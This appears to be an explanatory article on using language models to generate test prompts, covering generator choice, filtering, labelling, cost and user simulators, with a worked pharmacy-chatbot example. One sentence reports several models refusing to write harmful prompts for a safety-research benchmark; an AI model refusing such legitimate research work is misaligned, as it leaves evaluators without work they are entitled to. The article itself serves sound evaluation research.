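# Test prompts written by language models: choosing the generator and checking the data

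## How language models are used to write test prompts

A test prompt is a message that an evaluator sends to an AI system to find out how the system responds. Developers and outside evaluators often have a large language model write these messages instead of writing them by hand. The model that writes the prompts is called the generator, the model or product under test is the target, and the model that scores the target's replies is the judge. Some prompts are ordinary requests, while others are adversarial, meaning they are intended to make the target fail or misbehave. Researchers at DeepMind had one language model write adversarial prompts to test another as early as 2022.

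### Why evaluators generate prompts

Writing prompts by hand is slow. For *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025), Kapania, Ballard and colleagues interviewed 29 practitioners and responsible-AI experts in the United States in 2024. One, who worked on automated red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses), said a hired security expert could need 45 minutes to produce a single sample. Others had a few weeks to write thousands of prompts and run them. Generating prompts with a language model costs little. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether models follow their developers' published rules of behaviour, used 2,360 generated prompts, and all its text generation cost about $60.

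Many evaluators cannot get real user messages, which would often make better test prompts than generated ones. One practitioner interviewed by Kapania and colleagues had to delete customer feedback after 30 days and answer legal requests about it, but neither duty applied to a synthetic version. OpenAI acknowledged in June 2026 that laboratories usually cannot share user conversations with academics or independent safety organisations. A product that has not launched has no user messages to draw on. In their developer guide *What is the best approach for generating synthetic data?*, Husain and Shankar (2025) recommend generated queries for that situation and for testing a known failure that real data rarely contains.

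Practitioners disagree about how far to rely on the method. In *Generate, Evaluate, Iterate* (Do, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025), 24 practitioners wrote scoring rules for a judge, once with a tool that generated test cases and once with cases they wrote themselves or picked from ten real examples. They produced more and longer cases with the tool, and 83% preferred it. The resulting rules were about as good either way, so the tool mostly saved labour. In earlier interviews by the same research group, reported in *Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Santillán Cooper, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025), only one of five practitioners regularly used generated data for testing.

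### An example: a pharmacy's chat assistant

Suppose a pharmacy chain is about to put a chat assistant on its website. The assistant should answer routine questions about medicines, such as whether to take a tablet with food, and refer risky ones, such as what to do after giving a child a double dose, to a pharmacist. No customer has used it yet, so the evaluator has a language model write 400 test prompts, 200 labelled "answer" and 200 labelled "refer". The label records the correct outcome for each prompt. The assistant fails if it sends a customer to the pharmacist needlessly or answers a question it should have referred.

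The generator can be a base model or an assistant model. A base model has learned only to continue text. Given the top of a page of customer questions, it writes what might plausibly come next. An assistant model has had further training to follow instructions and help users, so the evaluator can tell it to write 20 questions from worried parents. That training has side effects. One practitioner interviewed by Kapania and colleagues had an assistant model play a user who tries to draw out stereotypes. When the model being tested declined, the model playing the user congratulated it, which ruined the test.

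Both kinds of model write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a score *z* for every possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws a token at random. This drawing is called sampling, and because of it one instruction can yield many different prompts. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how adventurous the draw is:

probability of token *i* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

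If the next word at temperature 1 is "ibuprofen" with probability 80% and "naproxen" with probability 20%, the split becomes 94 to 6 at temperature 0.5 and 67 to 33 at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely word. SpecEval used 0 so others could reproduce its prompts, while Santillán Cooper and colleagues used 1 to get more varied ones. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that raising the temperature makes generated data more diverse but less often correct.

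Evaluators also use embeddings to find prompts that mean the same thing but are worded differently. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "Can I drink wine on amoxicillin?" and "Is alcohol OK with my antibiotic?" share no words, but their embeddings are similar, so a program can flag them as near-copies.

### From specification to score

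The work starts with a specification, a written description of what the target should do, who will write to it and what counts as a failure. For the pharmacy, this includes a list of what makes a question risky: pregnancy, a young child, a possible overdose, a second prescription medicine. The evaluator also has to define where a task begins and ends because, as Zhao (2026) points out in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, resolving one billing dispute may take several turns. Gaps in the specification cause wrong labels later. If the list omits herbal remedies, for example, it is unclear which label a question about St John's wort should get.

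The evaluator next writes the template, a fixed instruction to the generator with slots for topics or examples. Husain and Shankar warn that a bare request for test queries gives generic, repetitive results. They advise the evaluator to list the ways users' messages differ and to write 20 combinations by hand. One combination for the pharmacy might be children's paracetamol, a worried parent and a dose already given. A model then adds more combinations and, in a separate request, turns each one into a message. Small faults in a template can spoil a whole set of prompts. A practitioner in Kapania and colleagues' study wanted prompts about many cultural identities, but all the output was about tacos because one example inserted into the template mentioned Mexican food.

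The third choice is the generator and its settings. Kapania and colleagues found that teams made this choice ad hoc, taking the newest model or the most powerful one they could afford. It deserves more thought, because the generator affects what the prompts are about as well as how well they read. In *Bloom* (2025), Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues describe an Anthropic tool that writes test scenarios for a given behaviour. When they used it to produce political questions, GPT-5 wrote largely neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more Democratic-leaning ones than any other model they tried. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro because it would write harmful prompts for safety research, which several other models refused to do.

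A filter then removes or repairs bad prompts. *STELLAR-E* (Sordo, Du and colleagues, 2026), a pipeline built at Deutsche Bank, has a model grade each generated question from 1 to 10. It sends questions that score below 8 back to the generator with comments and discards those that do not improve. It also uses embeddings to drop near-copies and can rewrite questions to make them harder. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) filters for realism instead. A model reads a numbered list of messages and picks the one least likely to come from a human, based on signs such as overly perfect grammar in a casual setting. Any such filter may keep the prompts that the grading model rates highly and throw out the odd messages that real people send.

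Filtering can also change the test result. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the stronger target in Sordo and colleagues' study, scored 8.17 out of 10 on an established set of human-written English questions and 9.43 on the study's basic generated set. Removing near-copies from the generated set lowered the score to 9.14, and also making the questions harder lowered it to 8.74.

An evaluator can take each label from the template, recording "refer" after asking for a "refer" question, or have a person or model label the finished prompt. The first method takes little work, but the label is reliable only if the generator followed the instruction. A generator asked for a routine question might write "Can I take ibuprofen with my usual tablets?" The safe reply depends on what the tablets are, so the correct label is "refer". In *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), a safety benchmark, one model writes ten prompts for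 each label, and a second model grades how well each prompt fits its label and rewrites the poor ones. The Taiwanese team had human annotators confirm the labels on a large part of its data. Such thorough checks seem uncommon, since most of the validation that practitioners described to Kapania and colleagues was "eyeballing".

The evaluator then sends the prompts to the target, after deciding which version to test, which instructions and tools to give it, and how many replies to collect for each prompt. A test of the bare model, without the pharmacy's instructions and medicines database, measures a product that no customer will use. A single reply per prompt can also mislead, because the target samples its words and may answer the same prompt differently each time. Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Some scenarios consistently drew out the behaviour and some consistently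 did not, but others drew it out in some runs and not in others.

In the pharmacy case, the judge has the fairly simple task of deciding whether the reply answered the question or made a referral. Some replies do both, so the specification has to define how to count them. Evaluators can check a judge by comparing its scores with human scores. Gupta and colleagues did this for 11 judge models, using 40 transcripts they had scored by hand. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, reached a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean that it ranked the transcripts in the same order as the humans. They had refined the judge's instructions using the mistakes of that model and one other, which probably raised the correlations of both.

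The last step turns the judgements into a score, usually the share of prompts on which the target failed. If the pharmacy's assistant wrongly answers 40 of the 200 "refer" prompts, its failure rate on them is 20%, with a margin of sampling error of about 5.5 percentage points either way. That margin assumes 200 independent trials, so the true uncertainty is larger if the generator repeated the same few questions.

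### Estimating ordinary performance and searching for failures

Which prompts belong among the 400 depends on whether the pharmacy wants to estimate how often the assistant will go wrong with customers or to find as many weaknesses as possible before launch. Software engineers separated these aims long ago. In *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) call assessing existing quality "operational testing" and searching for defects "debug testing". Operational testing requires drawing test cases at random from the operational profile, which records what users send and how often. Debug testing tends to ignore that profile, so it gives no defensible estimate of reliability.

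Zhao applies the distinction to language models, and uses a classic study of nine large IBM software products to show why a count of faults says little about reliability. About a third of the observed faults were of a kind that each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year. Removing one fault that shows up every five years prevents 0.2. In symbols, the chance that the next message leads to a failure is

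Σ *P*(*x*) · *F*(*x*)

where *P*(*x*) is how often users send message *x* and *F*(*x*) is the probability that the target fails on it. A search for failures looks for messages with a high *F*. An estimate needs *P* as well.

In the pharmacy example, suppose the assistant fails on 4 of the 200 "answer" prompts (2%) and 40 of the 200 "refer" prompts (20%). Its failure rate on the set is 44 in 400, or 11%. If only 5% of real customers' questions are risky, the expected rate in use is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20%, or 2.9%. Zhao notes that testers can deliberately oversample failure-prone cases and then reweight the results this way. But reweighting requires the share of real questions that are risky, which nobody knows before launch, and it works only if the generated questions in each class are about as hard for the assistant as the real ones.

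The lopsided set is better, however, for finding failures. A random sample of 400 real messages would include about 20 risky ones, and the assistant would mishandle about four of those, too few to reveal a pattern.

Tools that report a frequency can make the two aims hard to tell apart. Gupta and colleagues present Bloom as a measurement tool and recommend Petri, another Anthropic tool, for open-ended exploration. But Bloom measures how often a behaviour occurs in scenarios that a model designed to bring it out. When the team compared ordinary models with versions instructed to show a particular quirk, Bloom separated the two for nine quirks out of ten. This supports using Bloom to compare models, but not to predict how often customers will see a behaviour. Husain and Shankar say that synthetic data cannot show how common a failure is in production.

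A company with real traffic can also test a new model on past conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers strip identifying details from such conversations and have an unreleased model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations, all from users who allow their data to be used this way. The pharmacy won't have comparable data until its assistant has been running for a while.

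### Four qualities of a good set

The practitioners in Kapania and colleagues' study most often wanted generated data to be varied and to resemble what people really write. A labelled test set should also have correct, balanced labels and be independent of the models under test.

Varied test prompts cover the range of situations that matter, as well as avoiding repeats. One practitioner measured variety by counting the redundant examples in a thousand calls to the generator. By that measure, 400 differently worded questions about painkillers would score well, even though they wouldn't cover insulin.

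Each label has to be right, and the share of prompts under each label has to suit the purpose. If 30 of the 200 prompts labelled "refer" are really routine, an assistant that handles all 30 properly will appear to have made 30 dangerous mistakes. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) finds that researchers have put far more effort into generating data than into auditing it, and mentions distorted proportions among the possible harms.

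Realistic test prompts resemble real use in content as much as in style. A red-teamer told Kapania and colleagues that the average user does not ask outright how to make a bomb, and that everyday questions more often lead to subtler harms, such as bias between colleagues at work. Similarly, a pharmacy customer may mention a pregnancy in passing in a badly typed question about hay fever, and a set of tidy, explicit questions would not test for such a case.

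Independence means that the test does not favour a model because that model, or a closely related one, wrote or graded it. Practitioners interviewed by Santillán Cooper and colleagues worried about such circular testing, and they recommend using separate models to generate and judge. Separate models from one developer may not be enough. In Sordo and colleagues' study, one Gemini model wrote the questions, another judged the answers, and the stronger of the two models tested was also a Gemini model.

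## Does a stronger model write better data?

A strong model often writes better test questions than a much weaker one. Among good models, though, scores on general capability tests are a poor guide to which will write the best set. Teams also tend to treat the generator's capability, the cost of its output, and whether it is a base model or an assistant model as one choice, when they are three. A more expensive model is not always more capable, and a base model can be larger than the assistant model that corrects its work. Most controlled experiments on these choices have measured training data, and only some of their findings also hold for test prompts.

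### Capability and price

*Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024; published at ACL 2025) introduces AgoraBench, a comparison in which only the generator changes. Six assistant models each wrote 10,000 training examples in each of nine settings. The settings combine three subjects (mathematics, code and following instructions) with three tasks (writing new problems with answers, answering existing problems, and improving existing problem-answer pairs). The team trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small base model from Meta, on each set of examples. Across the main and follow-up experiments, the generators wrote 1.26 million examples and the team trained 99 of these "student" models.

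The score for a generator is the performance gap recovered. It compares the student with the assistant model that Meta made from the same base model, reportedly using more than 10 million human-curated examples:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − base model's score) / (Meta's assistant's score − base model's score) × 100

If the base model scores 20 on a test, Meta's assistant scores 60 and the student scores 35, the student has recovered 15 points of the 40-point gap between the base model and the assistant, or 37.5%. A negative figure means the trained student scored lower than the base model did with a few worked examples in its prompt.

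The table gives 2024 prices per million output tokens. The problem-solving score is an average over six standard tests.

| Generator | Price | Problem-solving score | Gap recovered, new problems | Gap recovered, all nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $10.00 | 80.9 | 46.8% | 29.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $15.00 | 80.5 | 24.1% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | $0.60 | 75.4 | 25.3% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $1.79 | 75.0 | 10.1% | 11.3% |
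| Llama 3.1 70B | $0.40 | 69.6 | 24.9% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | $0.055 | 50.2 | 22.8% | 15.9% |

GPT-4o solved the most problems and also produced the most useful data, and the three best solvers were the three best generators overall. Among the Llama models, however, the 8B version produced more useful data overall than the stronger 405B version, at about a thirtieth of the price. Some individual settings show larger reversals. On new coding problems, data from Llama 70B and Llama 8B recovered 58.7% and 55.7% of the gap, while data from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 405B, which score higher on coding tests, recovered 23.4% and 12.6%.

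The best model also depended on the task. GPT-4o led on writing new problems, while Claude led on improving existing ones, with 17.9% against GPT-4o's 6.7%. A team might therefore benefit from drafting prompts with one model and revising them with another.

Kim and colleagues then looked for predictors of a generator's success. In each regression, problem-solving scores either explained less than a tenth of the variation in success or had no statistically significant relationship with it. Properties of the data did somewhat better: the quality of the answers, the difficulty of the problems, the variety of both, and how improbable the answers were under the student model before training. No single property dominated, and a combination of them with the problem-solving score explained 32.5% of the variation in the gap recovered. The paper's 93.4% figure is the share of variation in the measured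 properties that five summary components capture, not a measure of how well those components predict a student's improvement.

Newer work on training data also finds that stronger models don't reliably write better data. *Polyglot Teachers* (2026), a comparison across several languages, found that a generator's size did not significantly predict how well its data trained student models. Llama 3.1 70B ranked in the bottom half of generators for every student. *Ask to Distill* (2026) trained a model to write questions that would help one particular student model learn to code. Starting from the stronger teacher model gave no consistent advantage over starting from the student itself.

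### More attempts from a smaller model

A small model can make up for lower quality with more attempts. Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, compared two base models from Google, Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B, on the same computing budget. A model with *P* parameters needs about 2*P* arithmetic operations to write one token, so a solution of *W* tokens costs about 2*PW*. If both models write solutions of the same length, the budget for one solution from the larger model buys

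27 billion / 9 billion = 3

solutions from the smaller one. The models solved existing mathematics problems with known answers, and the team threw out every solution whose final answer was wrong.

When the 9B model made three attempts at each problem and the stronger model made one, the 9B model's coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct solution) was 11% higher on MATH, a set of competition problems. Its diversity, the number of different correct solutions per problem, was 86% higher. With 30 attempts against ten, coverage was 6% higher and diversity 125% higher. But some solutions reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, which checking the final answer doesn't catch. When the researchers read 50 solutions from each model, the rate of such errors was 7% higher for the 9B model. Models trained on the 9B model's data still performed better. A separate 7B model, for example,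 scored about 6% higher in relative terms at both budgets.

The smaller model's advantage depended on both the extra attempts and the answer key. When each model supplied one solution per problem, students trained on the 27B data did better. Without the answer key, more than 65% of the solutions from either model were wrong. Filtering with a judge model cut that to about 25%, but the 27B data was still slightly better. With a second pair of models, the weaker model's data was better even without an answer key. Bansal and colleagues compared 35 solutions per problem from Gemini 1.5 Flash with one from Gemini 1.5 Pro, for the same price, and students trained on the Flash data did better. With no filtering, two of the three students did better with five Flash solutions per problem than with 35, probably because the larger set contained more bad solutions.

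### Tasks where a stronger generator helped

The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes how NVIDIA replaced its data generator as better ones became available. An existing open model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, wrote the first round of training conversations. NVIDIA used them to turn an early version of its own 340-billion-parameter base model into an assistant. The assistant outperformed Mixtral, which shows that a model can surpass the one that wrote its training data. It then wrote the second round, which NVIDIA reports was of higher quality. However, the report gives no separate figures for this improvement, and the base model trained on the data had also improved between rounds, so it is unclear how much the better generator contributed.

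*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison because it used the same pipeline with two different generators. The goal was to train a model to write machine-checkable proofs that software is correct. The model trained on data from Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 39% accuracy with 100 attempts per task, while the one trained on data from o4-mini, a lighter model, reached 15%. A plausible reason is that a proof has to be right in every detail, so a generator that cannot do the task produces little useful training data. By analogy, a more capable generator should help the pharmacy more with writing and correctly labeling a question about a drug interaction than with writing ten ways of asking about opening hours.

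### Base models for drafts, assistant models for corrections

*BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 70B, giving each the same three examples. It measured variety by the average similarity between the embeddings of a model's outputs, where a lower figure means more variety. The base model averaged 0.313 on school mathematics problems and 0.350 on emails, compared with 0.421 and 0.450 for the assistant. In 500 messages for internet discussion groups, the base model covered 19 of the 20 groups, while the assistant missed at least six. The base model did this at a lower temperature, which would normally reduce variety. It was less varied than the assistant only on coding questions, where it kept repeating phrases from the examples.

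The base model's outputs were also of lower quality, so the team combined the two models in a method called Base-Refine, or BARE. The base model writes a rough draft, and the assistant model rewrites each draft separately, keeping its idea but fixing errors and making it more realistic. Rewriting hardly changed the average similarity, so the variety has to come from the drafts.

The team tested the method by training a small model on 1,000 generated mathematics problems and testing it on 500 real ones. The model scored 21.8% before training and 17.8% after training on the assistant's problems. When the assistant also corrected its own drafts, the score was 25.4%, and when it corrected the base model's drafts, the score was 29.8%. The correction step added 7.6 points, and using the base model's drafts added another 4.4. With 500 test problems, the second gain could be partly luck, although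 the team saw a similar gap of five points when GPT-4o did the correcting. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the method to write test sets, but they did not try this.

*Think Less, Label Better* (Shi, Macdonald and colleagues, 2025), from the telecoms company Ericsson, adapted Base-Refine to write questions and answers from technical documents. A filter then checked, among other things, whether the documents had enough information to answer each question and whether they supported the answer given.

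| | Base only | Assistant only | Base drafts, assistant corrects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power faults: share kept | 3.4% | 76.9% | 33.6% |
| Power faults: average similarity | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Technical standards: share kept | 21.5% | 26.8% | 49.2% |
| Technical standards: average similarity | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

At the rates for power faults, a set of 400 questions would take about 11,800 attempts from the base model, 520 from the assistant or 1,190 from the two together. On the technical standards, the filter kept the largest share of the combination's output, which was as varied as the base model's alone. The comparison is not quite fair to the base model, because the assistant that wrote the assistant-only set also did the filtering and may have favoured its own style. But the base model was larger, with 14 billion parameters to the assistant's 8 billion. Several of the filter's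 checks apply to answers, which many test prompts don't have, so a base model writing customers' questions might lose far fewer than 97% of them.

### What carries over from training to testing

A student model learns from thousands of examples together, so it can do well even when some are faulty. The students that Bansal and colleagues trained on the 9B model's data saw more wrong reasoning than those trained on the 27B model's, but did not reason wrongly more often themselves. A test set has no such tolerance, because each wrong label goes straight into the score. Suppose a target's true failure rate is *f* and a share *e* of the labels is wrong, unrelated to where the target fails. If a wrong label turns a pass into a failure and a failure into a pass, then

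measured failure rate = *f*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *f*)*e*

If 5% of the labels are wrong, an assistant that actually fails 2% of the time appears to fail 6.8% of the time. A second assistant that fails twice as often, at 4%, appears to fail 8.6% of the time, only about a quarter more than the first. Accurate labels therefore matter more in a test set than the training experiments suggest, and a cheap generator that makes up for its errors by producing more data is less useful unless someone can remove the errors.

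Parts of AgoraBench are also of little relevance to test prompts. Kim and colleagues trained their students only on the answers, so the gap recovered depends heavily on how good the answers were. The results for writing new problems are the most relevant to test writing, and those for answering existing problems are the least relevant.

The findings on variety apply better to test prompts, since variety is a property of the text whatever its purpose. Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data*, conclude that varied training data mainly helps a model with unfamiliar kinds of task. In a test set, variety matters for a different reason, because it determines which failures the evaluator has a chance to see.

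When nobody knows which generator is best for training data, *Polyglot Teachers* recommends choosing a capable one from the student's own model family. In a test, however, a generator related to the target model could give that model an unfair advantage.

### Comparisons on test questions

A few studies have directly compared how well different models write evaluation data. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) had six models from 2025 write exam-style questions in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. All six used the same subject outlines and the same quotas for topic, format and difficulty. Ten models then answered the questions, and automatic checks and a judge model removed those that were ambiguous, had a wrong answer key or broke the rules, leaving 14,893 of the original 16,669.

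The share of questions removed as faulty ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5 mini to 14.1% for Qwen3-Next. Zheng and colleagues also measured discrimination, the extent to which models that get a question right also do well on the other questions. GPT-5 mini again did best, scoring 0.301. Llama 4 Maverick came second (0.241) although 10.9% of its questions were faulty, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.205 with only 5.0% faulty. A set of valid questions may therefore do little to distinguish between the models being tested.

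Across six models, skill at answering questions had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with skill at writing them. With so few models, the true relationship could be fairly strong or absent. The paper also reports a correlation of −0.62 between faulty questions and discrimination, but this weakens to about −0.15 without GPT-5 mini. The ranking of the generators also changed from subject to subject, so a model that writes good computer science questions may not write good medical ones.

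An earlier study, *YourBench* (2025), had 26 models write questions about recent documents. Human raters judged 2,000 of the questions and found about 85% valid, meaning clear, sensible and answerable from the document. The model with the most valid questions, o3-mini (96%), scored lowest for variety, at 0.26 on a scale that compares the models with one another. Qwen2.5 32B scored highest for variety, at 0.93, with 81% valid. DeepSeek V3 did well on both, with 0.90 for variety and 90% valid. A model didn't need to be large to write valid questions, since Phi 4, with 14 billion parameters, reached about 85%.

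Capability seems to matter more when a model has to correct its own work. *STELLA* (2026), a test of search systems for aerospace documents, had large and small models write queries, then criticise and revise them. Revision made the large models' queries more answerable, but it made the queries of four small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) less answerable on average. GPT-5 with revision scored best. A small model may therefore be good enough to write drafts for a method like Base-Refine, but a poor choice for correcting them.

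These studies all used questions with a definite answer or a matching document. A model that writes good exam questions may still be unconvincing when it plays a customer. When NVIDIA had its models play users, it had to remove polite phrases, such as thanks, from their messages.

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) also used generated texts for training, but these were closer to chat messages. The texts were used to train probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state, to detect properties such as whether a message is harmful or the stakes are high. For one property, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the best generator with 590 examples, but with 80 it was worse than the much older Llama 3.3 70B. Mixing the output of four generators clearly helped for one property, made almost no difference for another and usually hurt for a third. A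 more detailed template sometimes mattered more than the generator. For one property, it raised accuracy (on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) by 0.14 to 0.18 for three of the four generators.

### Trying out the candidates

Rankings change with the task, so the safest way to choose a generator is to try several on the task itself. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of whether assistants overuse what they remember about a user, had each candidate write 180 queries, 30 for each type of task. People reviewed every query, and the paper compared the share of each candidate's queries that they accepted with what the queries cost.

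Human review is worth the effort at this stage, because model judges give different generators nearly the same scores. In *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026), a GPT judge's average score out of 5 was 4.66 for GPT's multiple-choice questions, 4.68 for Gemini's and 4.64 for real questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. A Gemini judge's averages for the three were also within a tenth of a point of one another.

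For the pharmacy, the useful figure is the cost of each usable prompt:

cost per usable prompt = (cost of writing + cost of checking) / share accepted

Suppose a pharmacist's check costs $1 per prompt. If a cheap model writes prompts for almost nothing and half are usable, each usable prompt costs $2.00. If a strong model costs 2 cents per prompt and 80% are usable, each usable prompt costs about $1.28. The strong model's higher price hardly matters, because checking accounts for nearly all the cost. If an automatic filter checked each prompt for a tenth of a cent, usable prompts from the cheap model would cost much less, but the saving on a set of 400 would be under $10. So price is rarely a good reason to choose a weaker generator for a test set of this size, although it can be for a training set of a million examples.

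A small trial can rule out a bad generator but cannot rank two good ones. If reviewers accept 80% of 50 prompts, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, and with 180 prompts it is still about 6. When two generators are that close, the pharmacy can compare how many of its risky situations each one covered and check whether either is related to the assistant under test.

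## Choosing a model to play ordinary users

Many of the pharmacy's customers will send more than one message. For example, a parent asks about a fever medicine, the assistant asks for the child's age and weight, and the parent gives only the age. To test conversations like this, an evaluator needs a user simulator, a model that writes the user's messages one at a time in response to the target. The simulator is usually an ordinary assistant model prompted to act as a customer. This is easy to set up, but a model trained to be a good assistant has habits that real users lack.

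### Why assistant models make unconvincing users

Developers train assistants to give complete, well-organised and agreeable replies, but people typing into a chat box save effort. They write briefly, hold back details until asked, repeat any question left unanswered, and leave once they have what they came for.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests for an airline and a shop. A language model normally plays the customer. The team recruited 451 people to play the customer on the same 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. People wrote three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, while GPT-4o did so in 1%. People used polite phrases in 15% of their messages, and GPT-4o used them in 49%. In one task, the agent asked a customer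 returning an air purifier for a name and ZIP code. The person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and took eight turns to finish the task. GPT-4o replied in full sentences and finished in three turns.

Assistant models also slip out of the user's role. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o as a user who asks a multiple-choice question. When the assistant replied that it didn't know and asked the user for the answer, GPT-4o supplied one 61% of the time. In a second test, the assistant could not answer a question and suggested another subject, and GPT-4o dropped its original question in 29% of cases. A simulated customer like this could hide a serious fault in the pharmacy's assistant, for example by going along with it when it offers advice on vitamins instead of answering a question about a double dose.

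### Training a model on the user's messages

Naous and colleagues trained a model called UserLM specifically to play users. They used WildChat, a public collection of conversations between ChatGPT and users in 192 countries. WildChat contained many near-copies, including one prompt template that appeared in as many as 81,196 conversations. After removing these, the team had 384,336 English conversations and trained the model on 343,951 of them. They put all of each person's conversations in the same split, so nobody in the test data also appeared in the training data.

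Assistant models learn to predict the assistant's next reply, but UserLM learned to predict the user's next message from the conversation so far and a short statement of what the user wanted. A conversation with three user messages gives four training examples, one for each message and one whose correct output is a marker that ends the conversation.

GPT-4o read each conversation and wrote a statement of the user's intent. For a user who asked for five beautiful sights in Algeria, the intent was to get recommendations of places to see there. An evaluator could not steer the simulator towards a particular task without an intent, and the simulator would just repeat an intent that included every detail. In early trials, the team found high-level intents more useful than either extreme, but it gives figures only for the comparison with no intent.

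Those figures use perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text of *N* tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σᵢ log *P*(token *i* | everything before it))

When given an intent, models trained with intents predicted real users' messages better than models trained without them. On PRISM, a separate collection of conversations, UserLM-8b, which has 8 billion parameters, had a perplexity of 7.4, compared with 36.3 for the assistant version of Llama 3 8B. A perplexity of 7 means that predicting each token was, on average, as hard as choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

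UserLM-8b started from the base version of Llama 3 8B. When the team started from the assistant version instead, a detector of AI-written text gave the simulator's messages an average 57% likelihood of being human, down from 80%. This version also copied more words from the intent and was worse at judging when to stop, though it was slightly better at staying in role and keeping to its request. Naous and colleagues suggest that base models start out closer to real users because they are trained mostly on text people wrote.

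The next table compares UserLM-8b with two assistant models. The researchers told both assistants to split information across messages, make occasional typing errors and avoid writing too much. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of wording in first messages | 66.1 | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Words shared with the intent (lower is better) | 9.7 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
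| Ending the conversation when the real user did | 15.3 | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| Likelihood of being human, according to the detector | 0.04 | 3.3 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Staying in the user's role | 80.2 | 38.9 | 94.0 | – |
| Keeping to the original request | 88.7 | 71.0 | 94.7 | – |

The score for endings combines the share of the simulator's endings that were correct with the share of real endings it matched. GPT-4o scored so low because it almost never ended a conversation.

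### Whether the lower score is the more realistic one

The researchers then used the simulators to test GPT-4o as an assistant, running ten conversations for each of 65 tasks. Each task was a school mathematics problem or a short Python program. The assistant solved 74.6% of the tasks when GPT-4o also played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues conclude that the lower figure is a more realistic estimate of how the assistant performs with real users.

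That may be partly right, since UserLM-8b varied its wording and pace much more than GPT-4o did. But most of the drop came from the mathematics problems, where the assistant's score fell from 85% to 46%. On programming it fell only from 70% to 63%. These figures imply that mathematics made up about a third of the tasks and caused about 70% of the overall drop. The assistant needed every piece of information in the mathematics problems to solve them, but UserLM-8b revealed only 76.5% of it on average, compared with 97.1% for GPT-4o. For example, an assistant can't work out a shopper's change without knowing the price. Real users leave things out too, but many would supply the price when asked or when the answer was obviously wrong.

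UserLM-8b also added demands that were not part of the task in 44% of conversations, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. Some were harmless examples, but others told the assistant to avoid certain built-in functions or to name the function "rabbit". Real users make such requests, but in a test they can make the task harder than the evaluator intended, or make good code fail a check written for a different name.

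The researchers also had to filter UserLM-8b's output to make it usable. They discarded messages longer than 25 words, because long messages tended to reveal the whole problem. They also blocked three common opening words, rejected exact repeats and prevented the model from ending the conversation. Some of the piecemeal style in this test therefore came from the filters. The experiment shows that the choice of simulator can change a score by 17 points, but because no people attempted the same tasks, it doesn't show which score is closer to what real users would get.

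Zhou and colleagues did compare simulators with human customers, with whom their agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded on 63.6% of tasks. General-purpose assistant models tended to make the test too easy when they played the customer. Most of them gave the agent a higher success rate, up to 77.8%. UserLM-8b and three other models trained to imitate people made the test too hard, giving the agent a lower success rate than human customers did. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to these simulators' difficulty in following complicated instructions, not to greater realism. UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent, and it put 4.8 order numbers, email addresses and similar details into each message, compared with 2.6 for people. These tasks may not suit it, since it learned from one-sentence intents and τ-bench gives the customer detailed instructions.

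A simulated customer can also make some tasks look too hard and others too easy. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks by how often a GPT-4o agent completed them in five runs with a simulated customer. The agent succeeded with 31% of American participants on tasks it had never completed in simulation, and with only 39% on tasks it had completed in three of the five runs. Chance probably explains some of the rise from 0% to 31%, because an agent that fails a task five times will sometimes succeed on the sixth attempt. It is a less likely explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%.

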